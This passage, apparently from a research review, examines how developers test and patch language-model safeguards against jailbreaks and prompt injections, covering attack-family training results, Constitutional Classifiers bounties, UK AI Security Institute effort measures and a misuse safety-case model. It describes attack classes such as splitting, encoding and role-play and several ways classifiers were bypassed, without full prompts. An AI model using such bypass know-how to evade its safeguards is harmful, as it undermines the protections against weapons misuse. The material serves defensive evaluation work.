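| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The average across the last three columns (PAIR, TAP and FewShot) fell only from 32.8 to 29.6 as the training data grew from one jailbreak family to three, then dropped to 7.2 once the data included those three attacks. Adding a family to the training data fixed that family but did very little for the others.

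These results cover one small model and one defence, and the families are named after attack tools, which may share weaknesses. PAIR and TAP, for instance, work in similar ways but were added to the training data together, so the table can't show whether training on one would have protected against the other. Chen and colleagues were also arguing for their own defence, which trains on simulated internal states and needs no jailbreak examples. It kept most success rates for the same six families below 5% across three models. If it also withstands attackers who adapt to it, developers would depend less on which jailbreaks they happen to have collected.

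### More attacks or more kinds of attack

A developer who can't collect every class could at least train on varied attacks. Damianakis and Psounis support variety by citing the rise from 25.7% to 30.7% reported in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on a fixed set of injections plus new ones from an attacking model that they rewarded only for success. The attacking model settled on two templates. After training, attacks succeeded more often in only one unseen family, InjecAgent, and the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The "before" figures also appear to come from the model with no training against injections. If so, the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding the two-template attacks, and the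 InjecAgent rise is weaker evidence against narrow training than it seems when quoted alone.

The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 61.9% to 49.5%. An adaptive search still succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 57.5% before the training.

To test variety more directly, He and colleagues gave the attacking model an extra reward for strategies unlike its earlier ones. They divided each run into five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. With the extra reward, the success rate of another unseen family of attacks fell from 50% against the first phase's defender to 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends suggest that variety helps, but the final rates differed by only five percentage points because the first defender in the varied run was much weaker.

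The defense worked better when He and colleagues also trained the model to reason about whether each action followed from the user's task. Unseen fixed attacks then succeeded 4.2% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded 27.5% of the time. This method is hard to apply to jailbreaks because it relies on the user's request being trustworthy.

*TRIDENT* (2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same harmful requests, rewritten with either one jailbreak tactic or many. The version trained on many tactics was the safest. Training also reduced the success of tactics outside the training data when they resembled those in it. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar result from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a study by Dabas and colleagues of the "skills" that recur across jailbreaks. For a training set of a given size, covering more skills made a model more robust to unseen attacks.

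He and colleagues cite the same line of work for the claim that later attacks often reuse and recombine strategies from earlier ones. If that continues, a developer who has patched enough of those strategies has also defended against much of what attackers will try next. But attackers had little reason to abandon the old strategies while those still worked, so the past record may be a weaker guide to what they would do once a developer had patched them all.

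### Leaving one class out

To support a claim about how a filter handles classes of attack it wasn't trained on, a developer has to leave a class out of training on purpose. The school's supplier could train its filter on examples of role-play and encoding attacks, then have testers attack it using only escalation. The testers would see how the filter responds and revise their attacks, up to a stated limit on attempts or time. The supplier would repeat the test with each class left out in turn.

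Let A(c, f) be the success rate of the best attack from class c that the testers can find against filter f. If f₀ is the unpatched filter and f₋c is the filter patched with every class except c, then

protection carried over to c = A(c, f₀) − A(c, f₋c).

Suppose a filter is patched using examples of role-play and encoding attacks, and the success rate of escalation attacks falls only from 50% of tasks to 48%. The patch gives almost no protection against escalation, however well it stops role-play and encoding. The supplier should report the result for every class of attack and keep the refusal rate on legitimate messages the same in all the tests.

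Deciding which attacks to leave out of the training examples is difficult because people often combine techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) notes this overlap and sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. A supplier leaving out encoding would also have to remove every role-play attack that uses encoding, and any variants generated from those attacks. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, removing Cipher alone would not be enough, since ReNeLLM attacks also use disguised wording.

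*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts by leaving one dataset at a time out of training, and compares this with leaving out whole categories of attack. Leaving out a dataset helps check whether a classifier has merely learned the quirks of its sources. But it doesn't show that the classifier can handle a new category of attack, because two datasets can contain the same category.

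The attacks also have to be adaptive. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a leave-one-family-out test of AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. It caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the family left out of training, with no false alarms. The detector may generalise very well, or the four families, which all pursue the same goal, may share the features it detects. The test used prepared attacks, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone deliberately making their attacks look different.

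Leaving out each class of jailbreak in turn requires training the filter once per class, which is practical for a small classifier. However, the testers already know about the omitted class, and the original filter may have been trained on examples of it. Passing the test would still be good evidence that a patch works on jailbreaks unlike the examples used to train it.

Developers more commonly run regression tests, which replay old failures to check that they stay fixed. These tests take little effort and are worth running after every update, because an unrelated change can undo an earlier patch. But a filter should pass a test made of the jailbreaks it was trained on, so passing is almost no evidence that it will block new ones.

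Damianakis and Psounis took prompt injections that had worked on an undefended model and replayed each one once, unchanged, against the same model behind each of three system-level defences. Across 351 scenarios, between 2.6% and 8.3% succeeded again, depending on the defence. They call these rates a lower bound on what their attack program could achieve, because it had no chance to adapt to the defences.

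### Patching as a way to raise costs

Defenders can argue that a patch is useful even if attackers later get around it. If each jailbreak takes effort to find and soon stops working, many attackers may give up.

The best evidence for this comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining reduced misses from 4% to 0.3%, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless messages. People did not need to label the new messages, because the detector's own labels worked as well.

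The method worked because these jailbreaks changed slowly. If an entirely new kind appears and the detector labels it harmless, the next round of training will reinforce the mistake. To catch such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that takes the request out of a suspected jailbreak, puts other harmful questions in its place, and checks whether the model answers them. This monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the first detector (4.1% at a false alarm rate of 1%) but found some new kinds that the first had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. They tested only single messages written by people and assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Their results therefore show that a defender can keep up with ordinary drift in jailbreaks, which is easier than keeping up with a determined opponent.

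A fast patch makes more work for an attacker who wants many answers than for one who wants only a few. Suppose a jailbreak takes 20 hours to find. If it yields 200 forbidden answers before the developer patches it, each answer has taken six minutes of work. If it yields only five, each has taken four hours. But an attacker who needs only one answer spends 20 hours either way, and Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm.

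Patching helps most against jailbreaks that people share. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers people who have no harmful plans but post jailbreaks that novices then use. It proposes that red-teamers keep working after release, searching the internet for jailbreaks and buying them, as a novice might. The school could stop most of a class from using a trick by catching it on the day it starts circulating, but the first student to use it would already have her answer.

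Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a method much like that of Peng and colleagues. The company believes it can fix jailbreaks quickly by generating synthetic jailbreaks similar to those it finds and training a new classifier on them. In a longer report on these safeguards, Anthropic lists rapid response alongside monitoring, access controls and payments for reported flaws, and expects the effectiveness of these measures to change as attackers and defenders adapt.

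For patching to wear attackers down, each new jailbreak must also be harder to find than the last. If patches protect mainly against the classes of jailbreak they were trained on, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an attacker who switches class may need no more than another 20 hours. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Piet and colleagues measured how long people took to find a new jailbreak before and after a patch, which a developer would need to know to claim that patching has this effect.

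## Anthropic's paid search for universal jailbreaks in its classifiers

Anthropic has published some figures on how long people take to find new jailbreaks as a defence changes. Since 2024 it has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a filter

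*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its filters on two lists in plain English, together called a constitution. One list describes forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals, and the other describes allowed content, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the second list, a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

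A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers in every category. Sharma and colleagues translate and reword this material, recast some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They also add ordinary harmless messages. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples.

The first version trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier screens the user's message, and it also blocks attempts to agree on a code for the answer. The output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it. After each token t, it estimates

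p(the complete answer is harmful | the first t tokens),

and the system cuts the answer off once this estimate passes a threshold. Training penalises wrong estimates at every point in the answer, which pushes the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early, before the user has read much of it.

### Why one method has to work on many questions

Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, which Sharma and colleagues define as methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain. They consider a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a long technical process. This person needs help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an occasional answer is of little use.

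Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a process has N steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, independently of the others. The chance of getting detailed answers on every step is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and an attacker may already know some of them, so the model shows only why partial success can be much less useful than it looks.

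Testing this way is also more practical, because the participants made hundreds of thousands of attempts and some were bound to get a bad answer from any version of the filters. A test that failed a version for one bad answer could hardly tell a good version from a poor one. Requiring a method to work on most of the questions also rules out most methods that depend on luck or on the wording of one question, and leaves the kind that a novice could copy.

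To decide whether an answer counts, Sharma and colleagues collect answers from a model without safeguards and have a language model turn them into a checklist of key information. Another model then scores each participant's answer against the checklist. An answer passes if it scores at least half the unguarded model's average.

### Two searches with different outcomes

Anthropic ran the first bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and had at least three blocked. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. After a first submission, they learned which of their answers had passed and could usually try once more.

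None of the 113 reports got passing answers to all ten questions, and nine got passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six, even with all of that participant's reports combined.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got the model to answer all eight of the challenge's questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for several questions.

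| | First bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Target questions | 10, on all four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Highest prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

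Sharma and colleagues roughly estimated the hours spent on the bounty from usage logs and checked them against participants' own reports. They say this may have made the total too high, so they report it as "over 3,000" hours. The demonstration's count of 339 participants matches the number who passed the first question, so it may leave out people who didn't pass it.

The two exercises took broadly similar effort, but only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. Three differences may explain this, though the published results can't separate their effects. The prototype in the first bounty was extremely strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In the demonstration, participants could have an automatic grader check their answers as they worked, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic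 also left the demonstration's classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them on a live service.

The grader was a weak point in both exercises. In the demonstration, it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, though Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all results. In the first bounty, many of the best reports gained points from very long answers or from questions reworded until they were nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

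Anthropic tested a sample of the participants' prompts on systems with different safeguards. A model with no safety training gave a passing answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filter. Safety training alone lowered the rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction, but this was a static test, because participants wrote the prompts against one system and did not adapt them to the others.

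One bounty report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but users can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

### What the 2026 version changed

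The prototype was too strict to deploy, so Anthropic built less restrictive versions and kept paying people to attack them. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later moved the participants to Claude Opus 4.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the original design, which judged questions and answers separately. Both involved familiar classes of attack. Some attackers used splitting, which breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others used encoding, in which the model disguises its answer so that a classifier examining the answer alone does not detect the harm.

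Such attacks also make the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. Under two attacks that combined splitting with disguised answers, it scored 49% and 32%. An attacker can therefore get past the filter and still receive bad advice. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

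The first change was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question that led to it. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request to disguise it. This version needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers.

To save computing, Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller one screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can make the stage very sensitive.

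The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that Claude computes anyway while writing:

p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations at one point in the text, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger an alarm. In a month of traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe at 55% and the second classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

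Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find a model's activations much harder to manipulate than its answers. That may be true for attackers who can only chat with the model. But Derya and Sunar, who had full access to a small open model, got past a detector that relied on activations.

### One serious failure in 198,000 attempts

For the new tests, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and kept the same pass mark, half the score of an unguarded model. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight. For each system, they divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of attempts. They left out participants with a refusal rate of 5% or less, who may have been using the free access for something else.

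| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing, relative to the old design | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

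The old design did much worse here than in the first bounty. Four of its 13 high-risk vulnerabilities got passing answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. The questions, prizes and exact classifiers had changed, but the system was also less strict. The version in the first bounty refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic had since tuned the same basic design to refuse very little.

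One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight questions, after 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. It worked on six or seven questions, since no attack worked on all eight.

Whether that attack was universal depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of target questions. The attack meets that definition, since it worked on six or seven out of eight. Their claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak holds only if the attack has to work on all eight.

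Anthropic calls the final system the most robust of the four, but too few vulnerabilities were found to show much difference between the last three. If the final system failed as often per attempt as the cascade, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. Even at the old design's failure rate, that chance would be about 12%.

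The rate per attempt also depends on how participants work. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave them free access instead of limited credits, which may have encouraged them to send more messages for each idea. That would lower the rate without improving the filter. But Anthropic also gave them example questions with scoring checklists and raised the top prize to $35,000, which should have made serious failures easier to find.

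The reduction in computing is much clearer. The first generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, while Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The paper's claim about refusals is less well supported. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. However, the 0.38% was the increase over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic had described that increase as not statistically significant. The old design's rate in the table is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third, and the two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The paper also describes the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some correct refusals.

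The average refusal rate over all traffic is a poor measure of how often scientists are refused, and they are the legitimate users most likely to trigger these filters. Suppose one conversation in a thousand concerns the relevant parts of biology or chemistry. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% could then mean that half of those conversations are refused. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

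### What a search for universal jailbreaks misses

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the first bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would already show a concerning gap.

The bounty's results support him. At the half-detail mark, even the most resistant question had four successful reports, and the easiest had more than 30. So the participants as a group got passing answers to all ten questions, although no single report did. Someone who collected or bought methods from several people would not need one that works on every question. The weaknesses in the grading make this less alarming, but the lack of a universal jailbreak certainly didn't mean that any of the questions was safe.

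A narrow jailbreak is enough for some attackers. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step already has the other nine answers and can check whether the missing one makes sense. The 2026 protocol does not count an attack that works on five of eight questions as high-risk, and Anthropic has cut the payments for attacks that work on fewer questions. This focuses effort on universal attacks, but it gives participants less reason to look for narrow ones or report them. A bounty could keep its top prize for universal attacks and still publish the success rate for each question, as Sharma and colleagues did.

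The target questions also limit what the results can show. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the standing programme as of March pays only for jailbreaks that get answers to a set of harmful biological questions. A long search that found none would provide no evidence about fraud or cyberattacks, and little about chemistry. Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the question set and the jailbreaks, including those Anthropic has already fixed. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks on a weapons filter, but readers have to rely on Anthropic for what the participants tried. Cunningham and colleagues report hours and attempts without dividing them by attack class, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1,736 hours covered many weaknesses or mostly one.

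The first bounty paid out about $20 per estimated hour and the demonstration about $15, far less than a skilled security researcher can make elsewhere. Most participants presumably earned nothing. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants could collect payment for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and that better incentives might have led them to stronger attacks. Counting hours also treats a newcomer's hour the same as a specialist's, a problem the UK AI Security Institute addresses by measuring expert effort.

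Nobody in the bounty found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in another footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What "none found" had established

Two later results support the same point about layered classifiers more generally. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that it found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and that Anthropic confirmed they would have met its bounty's standard. In *STACK*, the research organisation FAR.AI defeated a layered classifier system it had built from open models, with a 71% success rate on a set of requests for catastrophic misuse.

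The bounties still provide evidence about the attackers the classifiers were meant to stop. The institute needed months of development and used accounts that were exempt from banning, and it notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and smaller budgets. In the first bounty, no successful report used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. The few people who broke later versions typically worked for days, so someone copying a trick from a forum would probably have given up.

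The evidence applies to one version of the filters, at one level of strictness, attacked by one group of people using one set of questions. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours shows that such jailbreaks were hard for these participants to find. It doesn't show that none existed, since a test with zero successes only puts an upper limit on the success rate. This defence's record is a good reason to take that possibility seriously. Participants found no universal jailbreak in the first bounty, one within a week in the public demonstration, and four more in a version tuned for ordinary use.

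Anthropic made the same kind of claim in June 2026 for the classifiers on a new model, Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK institute had made early progress towards one.

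## The UK AI Security Institute's measure of expert effort

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. When every system can be broken, testing only whether a break is possible can't show which developers are doing better, so the institute also measures how much expert work each break takes.

Success rates had already stopped being informative by May 2024, when the institute tried simple jailbreaks on four leading models, repeating each attack five times. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, all four gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases, which was too close to the maximum for the rates to show much difference between a weak defence and a very weak one.

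A restriction that takes weeks to break may stop most people who would misuse the system, while one that takes ten minutes stops only those who barely try. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay cheap and widespread access to dangerous capabilities, giving others time to prepare.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. The institute looks for jailbreaks that reliably get forbidden answers that are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

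The report compares two unnamed leading systems, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. On one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. The other required a new jailbreak and over seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long. According to the report's text, the two tests were six months apart, but according to the chart's caption, the systems were released six months apart.

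The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as Anthropic's classifiers. It found little sign that more capable models are harder to attack. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, scores on a set of hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a later test by the institute on cyberattacks. In six hours of expert work, the institute developed a jailbreak that got forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express also reports that the institute took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

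### Why seven hours is not a property of the model

The times for GPT-5.5 and the seven-hour system don't show which was easier to break, because the two tests covered different subjects, and the subject alone can greatly change the time. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Xander Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build extra filters for biology alone, so a model that takes hours to break on that subject may take only minutes on others.

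Another team would probably have taken a different amount of time, and the same team might have too on a second try. If experts have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of searching, a single seven-hour search gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the average time. The gap between the two systems is less likely to be due to chance, because if they were equally hard to break, the second would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. So the second system probably was harder to break, but "40 times" is a very rough estimate of how much. Real searches are also less random than this calculation assumes, because experts try known methods first.

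The team's prior knowledge can matter even more. The ten-minute result depended on a publicly disclosed vulnerability, and without it the same system might have taken hours to break. Once the experts have a jailbreak for the seven-hour system, anyone they share it with can probably use it within minutes, even though the model hasn't changed.

Access to the defences also shortens the work of finding an attack. For tests on biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. According to CyberScoop, the institute could also use OpenAI's internal safety monitoring models. Seeing a filter's scores can speed up the search for an attack, as it probably did in the retest of the twelve defences.

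The time also depends on when the team stops. A team that stopped at the first forbidden answer would report less time than one that continued until its method worked on most requests. The institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, so the time to a first forbidden answer could be almost zero. If a team gives up after 20 hours, it has learned only that it would need more than 20 hours to break the system. Leaving these failed attempts out of an average would make the system look weaker than it is.

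Automation makes hours of expert effort hard to count. The Indian Express describes four of the institute's experts who, after a chatbot refused their direct requests, ran a custom program that sent it thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. If an expert spends two hours writing such a program and leaves it running for twelve, the effort could be counted as two hours or fourteen. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a processor used for AI, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. That is about a month on 1,000 such processors. Human hours can fall while total effort rises, so comparing human time with computing time requires a common unit, such as cost in dollars.

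Safety institutes in different countries also use different tests. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of a common standard between the British and American institutes. Measures of expert time are most useful for comparing systems that one team has attacked with the same access, subject and stopping rule.

### From hours to expected harm

A developer still has to decide whether seven hours is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues at the institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere, shows how it might do so. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer uses red-team results to estimate how many attackers would succeed and how much harm they would do. The work before the main calculation has four steps, each with an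 assumption that matters more than the rest:

1. The developer sets a limit on expected harm and asks experts how the model could push harm above it. The example considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Everything that follows depends on the experts not having missed another route to harm, such as a trained chemist who needs only one answer.
2. Experts write a set of harmful requests. The set has to represent what real attackers would ask. If they could get the same help through more innocent questions, the measured effort would be too high.
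3. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer plots how many requests each person has fulfilled against the time spent. The key assumption is that the testers are at least as capable and motivated as the novices. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who own no shares in the developer and earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards.
4. The developer accounts for bans separately. It leaves testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time it would take to get a new account. Another team measures that time, but it can't try illegal methods such as identity theft, so the estimate relies on experts' guesses about them.

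The main calculation assumes that safeguards slow attackers down without otherwise changing what they do. Let p₁(t) be the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds with an AI that has no safeguards, and p₂(t) the chance with safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and getting past the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days in total, then

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some will have given up by then. If f(t) describes how long novices persist, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average harm from a success, then

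expected yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer works this out for the safeguarded AI, using p₂, and for a world without the AI, using a third curve, p₀. The difference is the harm that the AI adds. (The published formula for the world without the AI contains p₁ instead, apparently a misprint.)

An example with invented numbers shows what a seven-hour jailbreak would mean in this model. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year and one request per working day, and a working day is seven hours. With no safeguards, an attempt has a 0% chance of success after 10 days, 4% after 30 and 18% after 100. The table gives the chances at the points where novices give up.

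| Days before giving up | Share of attempts | No AI | AI without safeguards | One jailbreak keeps working | New jailbreak for every request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 60 | 40% | 1% | 10% | 9.8% | 4% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% | 30% | 29.9% | 18% |
| Successes a year | – | 0.9 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

If one universal jailbreak keeps working, the novice loses only one day, and the AI adds 6.9 successes a year, compared with 7.1 if it had no safeguards. If the developer patches each jailbreak after one use, and finding the next takes another day, every attempt takes twice as long and the AI adds 2.5 successes a year. At £10 million of harm per success, the added harm is £69 million a year if the jailbreak keeps working and £25 million if each one is patched, although the first jailbreak took seven hours in both cases.

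In this model, safeguards that experts can defeat with a universal jailbreak after seven hours of work provide almost no protection unless patches force attackers to keep finding new jailbreaks and each one is about as hard to find as the last. The example assumes that novices are as quick as experts. The institute expects novices to take far longer, which would make the safeguards more valuable, but a novice who can copy a jailbreak from the internet doesn't have to develop one.

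The most important inputs at this stage are a and D, because the expected harm scales with both and red-teaming can't check either. If there are really 300 attempts a year, the expected harm triples. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose versions of them that overstate the risk. However, an overly cautious evaluation that keeps raising false alarms would burden developers needlessly.

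The last part of the safety case covers the period after release, when far more people can look for jailbreaks. The red team keeps searching, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated harm is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to make use of the model.

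That result depends on harm taking time to cause. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster in a few days, a month would be too long. Clymer and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to make an attempt, which seems optimistic.

### Test, fix and retest

According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute tests safeguards partly to inform governments and partly to help developers improve them. Its experts share what they find with the developers. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told the New York Times. Anthropic has had the institute and its American counterpart test several versions of its safeguards. OpenAI describes the biological misuse testing that began in May 2025 as ongoing and not tied to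 any one launch.

OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. The institute has no regulatory power, so it can't make a company wait for a retest before releasing a model. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that OpenAI later changed, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the released version.

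OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other external red-team campaigns. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, makes a fix and tests again. These are regression tests, so they don't show how long an expert would now need to find another jailbreak.

To find that out, testers have to search again on the version users will get. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing patches more thoroughly by editing a known jailbreak into several variants and giving each to a different tester. This would show whether a patch covers more than the original wording. But the testers all start from the same jailbreak, so they also need permission to abandon it and try a different class of attack.

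Suppose testers break the school's tutor with a role-play attack after six hours, and the supplier then patches the tutor so that this attack no longer works. If the testers can use only role-play, they might search for another 30 hours without success, and the supplier could announce at least a fivefold improvement. If they can switch to encoding, they might succeed in seven hours. Students can switch too, so seven hours is the better guide to how well the patched tutor would resist attacks.

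The result of a retest also depends on who does it. Testers from the first round already know the system, which should speed up their second search, but the developer has just fixed the methods they favour, which could make them slower than anyone else. To keep safeguards from overfitting to the red team's strategies in this way, Clymer and colleagues would let developers train on its attacks only as part of routine patching. A good retest would therefore include some new testers and report their times separately. It would also keep the same access and stopping rule and measure over-refusal.

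## FAR.AI's comparison of the cost of breaking four models

The number of expert hours needed to break a model depends heavily on who the experts are and what they already know. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to avoid this problem by running the same prepared attacks against several models and estimating the dollar cost of finding one that worked. In July 2026 it published the results as the AI Security Leaderboard, along with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists kinds of attack that any leading model should withstand. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

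### 1,500 attacks built from 67 techniques

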